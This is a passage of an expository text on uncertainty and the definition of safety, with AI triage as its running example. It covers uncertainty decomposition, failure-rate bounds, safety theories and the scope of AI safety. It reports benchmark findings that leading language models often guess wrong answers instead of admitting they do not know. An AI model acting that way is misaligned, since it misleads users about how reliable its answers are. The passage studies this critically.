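| Woman with a rare blood disease | 10% | 90% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

Both patients have an average prediction of 50%, so the total entropy is 1 bit for each. The two versions give the same prediction for the man, and more training data would probably not help him, although an examination might. For the woman, each version's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement between the versions. Records of more patients with her disease could show which version is right.

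### Why researchers dispute the split

Researchers disagree about what aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty mean, even in very simple cases. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a model that has narrowed the chance of a "yes" to either 0% or 100%. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum as measured by mutual information, because the two possibilities contradict each other completely. Researchers who instead count how many explanations remain plausible would put it near its minimum, since only two are left.

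The meaning of aleatoric uncertainty is also disputed. Both high and low body temperatures can be signs of sepsis, so a model that can only raise its risk score as temperature rises will misjudge some patients, however many records it is trained on. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because more data would not remove it, while others call it epistemic because a more flexible model would. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that developers who call an error aleatoric may stop trying to fix it.

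Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to separate in experiments. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests of many methods in which the two estimates rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. *Position* (2026), a later paper with the same short title, cites three studies in which aleatoric measures were better than epistemic ones at detecting data unlike the training data, which is what epistemic measures are supposed to do. Estimates for real patients may therefore seldom show a contrast as clear as the one in the table.

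Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the mutual-information measure can contradict the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data removes. To adapt the proof to the triage desk, suppose that the assistant was trained only on adult records and the hospital opens a children's department. In children, a certain reading is either always an emergency or never one, and the developers think both equally likely. The mutual information is 1 bit and would stay there after another million adult records, but a single record of a child with that reading would reduce it to zero.

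Young therefore separates epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce from epistemic uncertainty that only data from another source can reduce. Comparing versions of a model may not reveal the second kind. Young shows that, under some kinds of training, the disagreement between versions shrinks to nothing while the real uncertainty stays the same. Every version of the assistant might then rank the children the same way without a good basis for doing so.

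Defenders of the usual definition can say that "reducible" always meant reducible by some kind of data. Young answers that developers' methods assume more data of the same kind, for instance when a system marks its most uncertain cases for further sampling. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) sensibly suggests calling uncertainty reducible only with respect to a stated resource. A manager with a limited budget needs to know whether to pay for adult records, children's records, blood tests or a more flexible model, and she can't work that out from the label "epistemic" alone.

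Language models complicate the split further because they can ask questions. Suppose the assistant chats with arriving patients, and a man types that his chest hurts. No model could tell a pulled muscle from a heart attack from that message alone, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But if the assistant asks when the pain began, the answer may remove some of the uncertainty, which suggests that this part was epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the boundary becomes subjective in a conversation.

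They propose a separate category, underspecification, for cases where users leave out information or do not make the task clear. For example, a question about when the first Harry Potter film was released is underspecified if it doesn't name a country, because the date varies by country. In one collection of Google queries, researchers found ambiguities of this kind in 56% of the test questions. A model cannot learn in training what a particular user has left out, so it has to ask or state its assumption.

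*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) had already argued that two terms cannot cover all the concepts researchers need. Kirchhof and colleagues would still keep the terms if writers define them each time, partly because the terms help developers choose what data to collect. The criticisms apply most strongly to the practice of reporting one number as "the" epistemic uncertainty. The distinction remains useful for asking whether finding out more would help.

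### Outcomes nobody has listed

The entropy formula and Kaplan and Garrick's triplets both require a list of possible outcomes. Hansson's definition of uncertainty also covers cases in which people do not know what the outcomes might be, such as new types of failure in complex software. Suppose a fault attaches yesterday's records to today's patients. The assistant chooses only between "urgent" and "not urgent", so its predictions could have an entropy close to zero even while it ranks patients using the wrong records.

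Policy researchers speak of deep uncertainty when the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, how to model a situation, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. They usually advise looking for a plan that works tolerably in many different futures, even if another plan would be better in the most likely one. In the Society for Risk Analysis glossary, a system is robust to uncertainty if it achieves its goals despite large gaps between what people know and what they would need to know.

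Hansson illustrates the point with a supposedly unsinkable ship. Analysts calculate that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they are expected to save. He thinks a good engineer should include them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, and then the result would be disastrous. In the hospital, printed triage forms and nurses who can still sort patients without the assistant serve the same purpose as the lifeboats. They would help after a faulty update or after a failure that nobody had imagined.

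The argument doesn't show how much to spend, since almost any precaution could guard against some unimagined disaster. It is most convincing for cheap precautions that work against many causes, such as printed forms, and would be a poor reason to double the night staff permanently.

### Ambiguity

Some disagreements remain after the evidence has been collected. The Society for Risk Analysis calls a result ambiguous if people can interpret it in more than one way, and distinguishes two forms of ambiguity.

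Interpretative ambiguity arises when people read the same result differently. Suppose nurses overrule the triage assistant in 8% of cases. The vendor may take this as proof that staff are catching the assistant's errors. A ward manager may suspect that the nurses are wrong about half the time and are delaying urgent patients. More evidence can help, because doctors could review the cases and find out who was right.

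In normative ambiguity, people disagree about which values to protect, where to set a threshold or which goals to put first. A new version might find more sepsis by ranking many more patients as urgent, so that people with broken bones wait two hours longer. Everyone could agree on both effects and still disagree about whether the new version is better. Another study wouldn't settle that, so somebody with the authority to set priorities has to decide. Economists often use "ambiguity" to mean unknown probabilities instead, like those of Ellsberg's second urn.

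### What 10,000 tests without a failure show

Suppose that the vendor tests the assistant on 10,000 patients and finds no urgent patient whom it ranked too low. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If the true rate is p, the probability of no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0003

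If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. For any large number of tests n without a failure, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The network has 100,000 patients a year, so a perfect test result is still compatible with about 30 missed patients a year. Design A, which misses 10 a year, has a 37% chance of passing this test without a failure.

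The bound means that if the true rate were higher than 3 in 10,000, a test without failures would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 3 in 10,000, because assigning that probability requires a starting belief about the rate. A Bayesian who starts by considering every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely gets nearly the same limit, and an expected rate of about 1 in 10,000. Someone with good evidence from similar models could reasonably arrive at a lower or higher figure.

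The calculation also rests on several assumptions:

- The tests are independent. If the 10,000 cases are really 2,000 patients with five nearly identical records each, they contain much less evidence.
- The test patients resemble future patients. A test on adults in summer may reveal little about children during a winter flu epidemic.
- The system stays the same. The vendor's next update could change the failure rate, and so could a cut in night staff if the test counted failures after nurses' checks.
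- Reviewers recognise every failure. If they notice only half of them, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000, or 60 patients a year.
- Nobody has selected the result. The bound fails if the vendor repairs the model and repeats the test on the same patients, or reports only the best of several tests.

The 5% accounts only for luck in which cases came up, not for the chance that an assumption is false, which may be much higher than 5%.

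Stronger claims require far more tests. The vendor would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to show with the same confidence that the assistant misses at most one patient a year. That is as many patients as the network sees in three years, and the vendor would still learn nothing about the faulty updates of design B.

### How well models signal their own uncertainty

A doubtful prediction is less dangerous if the model flags it for a person to handle. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a "reject option", in which the model gives no prediction and a person examines the case instead. Developers commonly trigger it when a case lies close to the boundary between two answers. But where the training data contains few or no similar examples, the position of that boundary is mostly guesswork, so a case far from it can still be very uncertain. For rare combinations of features, Varshney and Alemzadeh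 would always have a person examine the case. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a newer approach that checks both how unfamiliar the case is and how undecided the prediction is. Either check can stop the model from answering.

Language models can simply say that they don't know, and the testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often they do. For its original test, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, compiled 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines a "hallucination rate":

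hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know.

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess, instead of declining to answer, on questions they cannot answer correctly. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

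A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows a lot. A model that refused every question would score 0%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test and also the highest net score, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the published figures imply roughly these results per 100 questions:

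| | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |

Fable 5.2 thus gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Argon is better if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a correct answer does good, and declining to answer does no harm. In a busy emergency department, however, declining half the questions would also do harm, because somebody would have to spend time finding the answers.

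Results have improved since Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported at its launch that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. But the measure can't distinguish a guess from a mistake the model appears sure of, and it counts a lucky guess as knowledge. It also tests facts, so it is only indirect evidence of whether a model would flag a patient whose ranking is doubtful. The hospital could measure that by counting how many of the assistant's wrong rankings came with a warning.

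The form of the warning may matter too. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that numbers suit automated systems, which can stop whenever uncertainty passes a threshold. For people, they expect an explanation in words to work better, partly because some users report trusting an answer blindly once the stated certainty is high enough. A nurse learns less from "70% urgent" than from a note that the pain could come from a muscle or the heart, and that a heart tracing would help to tell which.

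## Safety: low risk, acceptable risk, or more than either

*What is safety?* (Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell, 2025) surveyed 518 people in North America, most of them in construction, utilities, or oil and gas. It found no common definition of safety, even though about half the respondents were safety professionals and 45% had more than 20 years' experience. The respondents volunteered and only seven worked in technology, so AI developers might answer differently.

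Four definitions matter most for judging AI systems:

- Safety is the antonym, or opposite, of risk, so the lower the risk, the higher the safety.
- Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk.
- Safety is low risk together with low epistemic uncertainty about harm.
- Safety is the ability to succeed under varying conditions.

The Society for Risk Analysis accepts definitions of safety both as the antonym of risk and as freedom from unacceptable risk. The philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that safety is more than the antonym of risk because it also depends on epistemic uncertainty. Raheemy and colleagues mistakenly attribute the antonym view to the three philosophers in their table of definitions. The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel defines safety as the ability to succeed, an approach he calls Safety-II.

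The definition of safety affects how the hospital network would compare its two triage designs. Design A misses ten urgent patients a year, two of whom die. Design B has a 1% chance each year of a faulty update that kills 200.

| Definition of safety | Which design is safer? |
|---|---|
| Opposite of risk, with risk measured as expected loss | Neither, since both cause 2 expected deaths a year |
| Freedom from unacceptable risk | It depends on which risks the network and its regulator accept |
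| Low risk and low epistemic uncertainty | Design A, because a year of records can establish its error rate |
| Ability to succeed under varying conditions | It depends on how well staff catch A's errors and cope when B fails |

### Low risk and acceptable risk

Low risk and acceptable risk are easy to confuse. Material from the Swedish transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, presents the definition of safety as the antonym of risk next to one from international aviation, which defines safety as the state where risks are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level". But a high risk may be acceptable, as when an operation kills four patients in ten but the patient would otherwise die, though few people would call that operation safe. A low risk can also be unacceptable, as when a software bug kills one patient in ten million and the vendor could fix it in an afternoon.

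Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the benefits of taking it, the alternatives and the consent of the people exposed to it. In *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), the US scientist William Lowrance therefore separated measuring a risk, which scientists can do, from judging whether it is acceptable, which is a decision about values. Calling something safe means making the second judgement. An advantage of defining safety as freedom from unacceptable risk is that somebody has to make this judgement openly. The drawback is that a very dangerous operation counts as safe if its risk is acceptable only because the alternatives are worse.

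Demanding the lowest possible risk does not remove the need to judge what risk is acceptable. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff points out that a speed limit of 10 miles an hour would nearly eliminate fatal road accidents, and that closing the mines would end injuries to coal miners. Hardly anyone proposes either, because people value things besides safety.

*The Concept of “Acceptable Risk” Applied to Road Safety Risk Level* (2021) describes two common ways to set an acceptable level of risk. Authorities can look at what exposed people already seem to tolerate, as they traditionally do for road traffic, or they can fix a level in advance, as in aviation, rail and medicine. Fixed levels seem to be usual where people are passive potential victims. A fixed level suits the triage desk better, because patients didn't choose the assistant and have no way to assess it. But fixed levels can mislead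 when risks add up. A network that accepts any tool causing fewer than one death a year could install ten such tools and cause nearly ten deaths a year.

### The unsinkable boat

Acceptable levels usually refer to calculated risks. Hansson's unsinkable boat, with its lifeboats at $1 billion per expected life saved, is meant to show that a low calculated risk is not enough for safety. His argument has five steps:

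1. If safety is only the opposite of calculated risk, a design is safe once that risk is low enough.
2. The calculated risk of sinking is tiny, so by that standard the ship is safe without lifeboats.
3. The calculation does not include the possibility that it is itself wrong.
4. Because of that possibility, a good engineer would install lifeboats, and her reason would be safety.
5. So safety involves more than low calculated risk. It also involves protection against what the calculation leaves out.

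The hospital that cut its night shift after the triage assistant arrived repeated a mistake made with the Titanic. The ship had sixteen watertight compartments in its hull and could float with four of them flooded, so people believed it was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. About 1,500 people died. Hansson's lesson is that better early protection does not justify weakening later protection.

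Ordinary engineering practice also supports Hansson's view. Engineers who use a safety factor of 2 design a bridge to carry twice the greatest load they expect. Standard accounts give five reasons for such factors: heavier loads than expected, weaker materials, imperfect theories of how things fail, unknown types of failure, and human error. Probabilities can often describe variation in loads and materials, but the other three reasons concern mistakes in the calculation or its basis. Similarly, Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them in deep rock. Hansson says the full series of barriers would be unnecessary by the usual standards of risk analysis.

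The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the ship counts as safe without lifeboats. Lifeboats slightly reduce even the calculated risk, so anyone who defines safety as the opposite of risk can agree that they make the ship a little safer. The analyst objects only that they cost too much. The example is therefore a stronger objection to using calculated risk alone to decide what is acceptable than to treating safety as the opposite of risk.

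A Bayesian could also correct the calculation by including the chance of a mistake. Suppose the lifeboats cost $10 million and would save 2,000 people if the ship sank. A cost of $1 billion per life saved then implies a 1-in-200,000 chance of sinking. If there is also a 1-in-20 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and a 1-in-20 chance that the ship sinks if it does, the overall chance of sinking rises to about 1 in 400. The cost falls to about $2 million per life saved, which many governments would pay. If both added chances are 1 in 100 instead, the cost is about $48 million per life saved.

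Hansson doubts that anyone could make this correction accurately, since it is hard to see how a calculation could adjust for its own possible errors. The numbers partly support him, because the decision depends on two guesses that no records can confirm. But an engineer who installs lifeboats and refuses to pay for a second hull makes a similar guess, whether or not she writes it down.

### Aven's reply

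Terje Aven agrees that uncertainty matters for safety, but would keep the simple definition of safety as the opposite of risk. One definition of risk his committee wrote for the Society for Risk Analysis is the consequences of an activity "and associated uncertainties". If risk already includes uncertainty, then safety does too. An analyst describing the ship's risk as (C′, Q, K) would report the tiny probability of sinking as Q, and any doubts about the assumptions behind it as part of K.

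Möller, Hansson and Peterson reject defining safety as the opposite of expected loss, whereas Aven defends defining it as the opposite of risk in a broader sense. Much of the dispute is therefore about words, and either side could recommend the lifeboats. Aven's definition is neater, but it works only if people stop treating expected loss as the whole of risk, and many still do. A manager who hears that safety means low risk will probably ask for one number, so mentioning uncertainty separately is a useful reminder.

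Neither side has a simple way to rank two systems when the one with the lower estimated risk also has the weaker evidence. Suppose three years of reviewed cases show that a hospital's old model misses 2 urgent patients in 10,000, while a short test by the vendor suggests that a new model misses 1 in 10,000. If there is a 10% chance that the vendor's test was flawed and the new model really misses 30 in 10,000, its expected miss rate is 3.9 in 10,000, and the old model is the better choice. Someone who put that chance at 1% would choose the new model. These two people disagree about how far to trust the vendor's test, and changing the definition of safety would not settle that.

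### Absolute, relative and shared judgements of safety

Absolute safety means that a harm cannot happen, while relative safety means that it is unlikely enough. *Safety Engineering*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that people often mean absolute safety in everyday language, although engineers can achieve only relative safety. The US Supreme Court took the relative view in a 1980 case about benzene, which causes cancer, when it held that a safe workplace need not be free of risk. If the hospital tells patients that its assistant is safe, some may still think it is promising that nothing will go wrong.

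Ordinary language does not settle whether safety is all or nothing. In a study of how people use these words, *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015) found that people often say "safer", "riskier" and "more secure", which counts against treating safety as all or nothing. This is not conclusive, since people also call one line straighter than another while knowing that neither is perfectly straight. Boholm and colleagues also found that the nouns have so many senses that a single definition would be extremely difficult, and that everyday use only partly matches specialists' distinctions. People seldom use "risk" for a number. A patient who asks about the risk of the triage assistant may want to know what could happen to her, and would learn little from a probability alone.

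Safety can be understood as objective or subjective. Objective safety would be a fact about the system, regardless of what people believed. Subjective safety is a person's belief or feeling that she is safe. A patient can feel safe even when the assistant has wrongly put her at the bottom of the list. Two centres working with the World Health Organization tried to cover both kinds of safety in one definition. According to Raheemy and colleagues, however, many injury-prevention programmes concentrated on what they could measure, such as injury rates.

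Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, argued that strictly objective safety is unattainable because every evaluation of risk in a socio-technical setting is an estimate and always involves some epistemic uncertainty. He also didn't want safety to depend on each person's feelings, so he settled on an intersubjective concept, which relies on judgements that informed people can share on the best available evidence. He regarded this as the nearest anyone can get to objectivity.

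The argument from estimates doesn't establish Möller's conclusion by itself, because thermometer readings are estimates too, and temperature doesn't depend on agreement. The conclusion follows more directly from including epistemic uncertainty in the definition, which makes safety depend on what people know. Oddly, the triage assistant would then become safer on the day auditors confirmed its error rate, even if no patient received different care. If the experts of 1912 had good reasons to think the Titanic unsinkable, it would have counted as safe until it hit the iceberg. It seems more natural to say that they had reasons to call it safe and were mistaken. The intersubjective concept is more useful for judging decisions, since people can fairly blame the hospital's managers for ignoring evidence but not for lacking evidence that nobody could have obtained.

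### Safety as the ability to succeed

Hollnagel starts from what goes right. He calls the traditional aim of having as few things as possible go wrong "Safety-I", and the aim of having as many as possible go right "Safety-II". *From Safety I to Safety II* (2022), a white paper on this approach, attributes good performance to people's ability to adjust their work to the conditions, not to their following instructions. The triage nurse who re-examines the whole waiting room every half hour is making such an adjustment.

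In slides for a health-care audience, Hollnagel (2017) warned that limiting variation to prevent failures also prevents successful everyday work. For example, a rule that nurses must follow the assistant's ranking would stop a tired nurse from wrongly moving a patient down, but it would also stop an alert nurse from moving up the woman with early sepsis. According to *Resilience Engineering* (2016), Safety-II rejects the assumption that failures and successes have different causes. If they have the same causes, removing those causes would make success less likely too.

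When the number of patients is fixed and each counts as either a success or a failure, having the fewest failures is the same as having the most successes. The two aims differ when the number of patients changes. A closed emergency department makes no triage errors, so it is perfect by the Safety-I count but achieves nothing by the Safety-II count. If design A let the network treat 110,000 patients a year instead of 100,000, with the same error rate, there would be 9,999 more successes and one more missed patient. This would be an improvement in safety under Safety-II, but most people would call the service better, not safer. Counting successes would also let a manager advertise a 99.99% success rate without mentioning the patients who died.

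Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects the contrast. In *Safety III* (2020), she writes that Hollnagel's Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. A later paper with the same main title (2026) gives radiation therapy as an example of modern practice, in which engineers examine diagnosis, treatment plans and procedures as well as the machine. Leveson has a rival approach, but the example shows that one can study everyday work without redefining safety as success.

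In *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, Aven (2022) criticizes the literature on these approaches for saying little about risk, even though the concept would help people decide which approach suits a situation. At the triage desk, for example, letting nurses overrule the assistant makes patients safer only if their changes prevent more harm than they cause, and checking this requires counting failures. Safety-II is therefore more convincing as advice to study how nurses normally keep patients safe than as a definition of safety.

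### Safety in machine learning

Varshney and Alemzadeh applied Möller, Hansson and Peterson's definition of safety to machine learning. They define safety as minimising both the risk (expected cost) and the epistemic uncertainty of harms. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its cost exceeds a threshold. Developers can concentrate on reducing average error when costs are below that threshold, but must also reduce uncertainty when costs are above it.

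*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016), an earlier version of the work, divides applications into two types. Type A includes medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, where a wrong prediction can ruin someone's life. Type B includes choosing the top story on a news site or the compression level of a video. Type B applications usually have lower stakes, and also less uncertainty because their developers can often learn from billions of examples.

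Because of the threshold, developers don't have to treat every bad film recommendation as a safety problem. The threshold works less well when many people each bear a small burden. If the triage assistant makes 20,000 patients with minor injuries each wait an extra hour, perhaps no single wait passes the threshold, but together the waits amount to more than two years. Varshney and Alemzadeh also leave out delayed and hypothetical harms, such as those to someone who sees advertisements only for low-paid jobs, although which harms should count is disputed.

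General-purpose models make the two types harder to apply. The same chatbot may suggest a recipe and then advise someone with chest pain. The type therefore depends on the use, so a developer who can't predict how a model will be used can't assign one type to the whole model.

The weaknesses of minimising average loss, such as poor handling of unfamiliar or rare cases, therefore matter most in Type A applications. If a model will diagnose only a handful of patients, Varshney would worry more about its maximum error than its average error.

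### Four strategies for safer design

Möller's *Thick Concepts in Practice* covers 24 principles from safety engineering, sorted into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards. Varshney and Alemzadeh apply the same four categories to machine learning.

**Inherently safe design** removes a hazard instead of controlling it, for example by filling an airship with a gas that cannot burn. In machine learning, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend models whose rules people can read, and inputs that cause the outcome. At IBM, they used readable rules to predict which employees would resign. The rules showed that some predictions depended on contracts that obliged staff to stay for a fixed time after IBM bought their company, a pattern that would not last. A triage model might similarly learn that patients with an early blood test are urgent, because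 nurses had already recognised the urgency and ordered the test. It would fail in a hospital where nurses order tests later. An explanation added afterwards to an unreadable model is not inherently safe design, because it is not the rule that the model uses.

This strategy is hard to apply inside a general-purpose model. Nobody can read its billions of parameters as a list of rules, and developers can't restrict it to a few causal inputs because users can type anything. Developers can still remove hazards from the system around the model. If the hospital used such a model for triage, it could block the model from sending patients home or changing their records.

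**Safety reserves** leave room for error. If the assistant estimates that a patient can safely wait 60 minutes, the hospital could see her within 30, which would be a safety factor of 2. Developers can also build a reserve into training. Let θ stand for an unknown condition, such as whether there will be a flu epidemic. R(h, θ) is the risk of model h under that condition, and R*(θ) is the lowest risk the developers could have achieved if they had known θ. They then choose the model h with the smallest value of:

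max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ)

The table gives invented numbers of missed patients per 100,000.

| | Normal winter | Flu epidemic | Largest ratio to lowest achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest achievable | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 6 | 40 | 4 |
| Model 2 | 9 | 14 | 1.8 |

If one winter in 20 brings an epidemic, model 1 has the lower average, with 7.7 missed patients against about 9.3. Model 2 still scores better under the formula because its result is never very far from the best possible. But developers have to list the conditions first, so the formula gives no protection against a failure nobody has imagined. For a general-purpose model, any such list would leave out most of the situations in which people use it. Simple reserves, such as halving the waiting time, transfer better to such models.

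Varshney and Alemzadeh also propose a reserve for fairness, under which the risk to a protected group may be at most 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. But their formula compares each group's total contribution to the risk, not the risk per person. If the protected group made up 10% of patients, the formula would allow each member to face about eleven times the risk of other patients. Developers should first divide each group's total by its size.

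**Safe failure** means that a system stays safe when it stops working, like a train that brakes if its driver lets go of a handle. One version is the reject option, in which a model hands a doubtful case to a person. This is safe only if a person is available and has enough time to act, so it would not be safe for the assistant to hand over 40 cases at 3 a.m. to a hospital that has cut its night shift. When a surgical robot fails, surgeons can switch to conventional techniques or restart it, but Varshney and Alemzadeh report that incidents still harmed patients, often through a combination of broken instruments, surgeons' actions and patients' medical histories.

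General-purpose models can decline to answer, though leading models still often guess. Stopping partway through a long task can be dangerous. If a model halts while merging two sets of patient records, some patients may be left with the wrong medication list. Failing safely then also requires a way to undo the work.

**Procedural safeguards** are measures outside the system's core design, such as audits, training and posted warnings. The hospital could review a random sample of low-ranked patients every month and train nurses to recognise the assistant's typical errors. Organisations can apply these measures to general-purpose models with little change, although an audit of one use reveals little about another. Openness is harder to achieve for these models. Varshney and Alemzadeh hoped that the public could inspect open-source code and open data, but the companies with the most capable models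 now keep their training data and model parameters private. Outsiders can test how those models behave but will find it much harder to learn why they behave that way.

Hansson lists multiple independent barriers as a separate design principle, and their independence matters a great deal. Suppose the assistant and a nurse working alone each miss 1 urgent patient in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss the same patient in 1 of 10,000 urgent cases. If the nurse sees the assistant's ranking first and overlooks half of the patients it missed, the rate is 1 in 200, which is fifty times as high. A second general-purpose model, trained on much of the same text, may also share the assistant's errors. Before relying on the nurse or the second model as a check, the hospital could have each sort a sample of past patients without seeing the ranking, and count how often each misses the same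 patients as the assistant.

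## Which harms AI safety covers

A hospital has to decide which harms count as failures before it can measure how often its triage assistant fails. Defining safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm does not specify which harms to include. *Solutions for frontier AI safety* reports that no standards body or international organisation has yet set a shared formal definition of AI safety. Researchers, companies and governments therefore use the term for very different sets of harms.

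### How the concept spread

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) measure how far the concept of safety has moved from safety engineers' traditional list of harms: those to human health, property and the environment. Under health, engineers mostly counted death, physical injury and severe psychological injury such as trauma. They also studied tiredness and mental overload, for example when a crowded cockpit display slows a pilot's reactions.

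The psychologist Nick Haslam calls the gradual widening of concepts related to harm "concept creep". In the 1970s, bullying meant repeated, intentional aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. The concept later grew to include new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or abusing someone online, and milder behaviour, including one-off or unintentional acts.

Fearnley and Habli argue that the concept of safety has expanded to cover new kinds of harm and less severe harm since engineers began to build AI systems that adapt, converse and reach millions of people. They point to two new kinds of harm. The first is systemic injustice. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, listed systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among the matters relevant to safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wanted a definition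 broad enough to include poor working conditions among the people who help to produce AI. The second is existential risk, the danger that AI causes human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. As evidence of the expansion to less severe harm, they cite proposals to test language models for their effects on users' mood and emotional wellbeing.

These examples show that people now use the word "safety" for such harms, but not how often or since when. The baseline also fits some parts of the history better than others. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety as a research field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about superintelligent machines from the start. For existential risk, then, it may be more accurate to say that two groups used the same word than that one concept grew. Extinction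 is also not an entirely new kind of harm, since death has always been central to safety. The newer worry, which Fearnley and Habli also mention, is that people might survive but lose control over their future.

Fearnley and Habli describe two benefits of the spread but don't say whether it is good overall. Assessors who consider more kinds of harm are more likely to notice how risks interact, and developers who write a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use) have to state which harms they mean. The second benefit is more a hope than a finding. A vendor can also exploit a wide concept by calling its product safe without saying from what. The hospital could require a list of harms whichever concept it used.

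The drawbacks are quarrels between factions, an overloaded discipline and "safetywashing", in which companies present general improvements in a model as progress on safety. There is good evidence of the division, but not of its cause. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, the field that studies unfairness and other social effects of AI.

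### The proposal to include every harm from AI

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) want to end this division by redefining the field. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on racial bias and privacy would then belong to the same field as work on AI-assisted terrorism. Some moral questions would remain outside it, such as who may legitimately hold power, what justice requires for people whom AI has already harmed, and how AI might improve political representation.

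Their method is conceptual engineering, in which philosophers assess and improve concepts instead of only describing how people use them. They ask which concept of AI safety would best explain what the field's central research programmes have in common and best help to reduce the harm that AI causes.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare their proposal with two narrower concepts. The first restricts AI safety to catastrophes from future systems. They object that this would leave out much of the field's central work. Researchers who study why models fail on unusual inputs, or how models work internally, mostly experiment on existing models, and their results apply to small harms as well as large ones. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because its training data contained such material.

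They also think this restriction would make the field worse at reducing harm. Funders would automatically give low priority to work on present harms, and governments would not consult the people who know most about those harms. If two teams ran similar experiments, only the one that linked its results to future catastrophes would count as doing AI safety.

The second concept treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, defined by methods such as identifying hazards and analysing risks. This definition would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, and proposals to license the training of very large models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think both could reduce harm, so they see no reason to exclude them for using methods from outside safety engineering.

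Safety engineers have good reason to insist on their methods, because hazard analysis is designed to find cases where a system does what it was meant to do and still endangers people. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that AI developers often equate safety with a system doing what its makers intend. But if managers want the waiting room emptied quickly, an assistant that helps them do it could still endanger patients. Engineering methods can also cover a broad range of harms. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) starts from safety engineering and concludes that AI safety should focus on present harms, which fall disproportionately on marginalised communities.

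The Safety Conception explains well what the field's varied projects have in common. The argument that it would reduce more harm is less convincing, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a community that ranks all projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. Such a community would do well almost by definition, but renaming a field doesn't make its funders rank projects that way. Specialised fields can also divide the work between them, just as a hospital can treat hearts in one department and broken bones in another. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's complaint about the two teams also applies to their own definition, which depends on what researchers aim at. If one team improves a triage model to prevent deaths and another makes the same improvement to win a competition, only the first is doing AI safety under that definition.

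### Objections to a broad concept

In 2023, governments at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England signed a declaration that also mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained, in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), that the declaration had "stretched" safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti made a similar point by imagining that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination and help workers who had lost their jobs.

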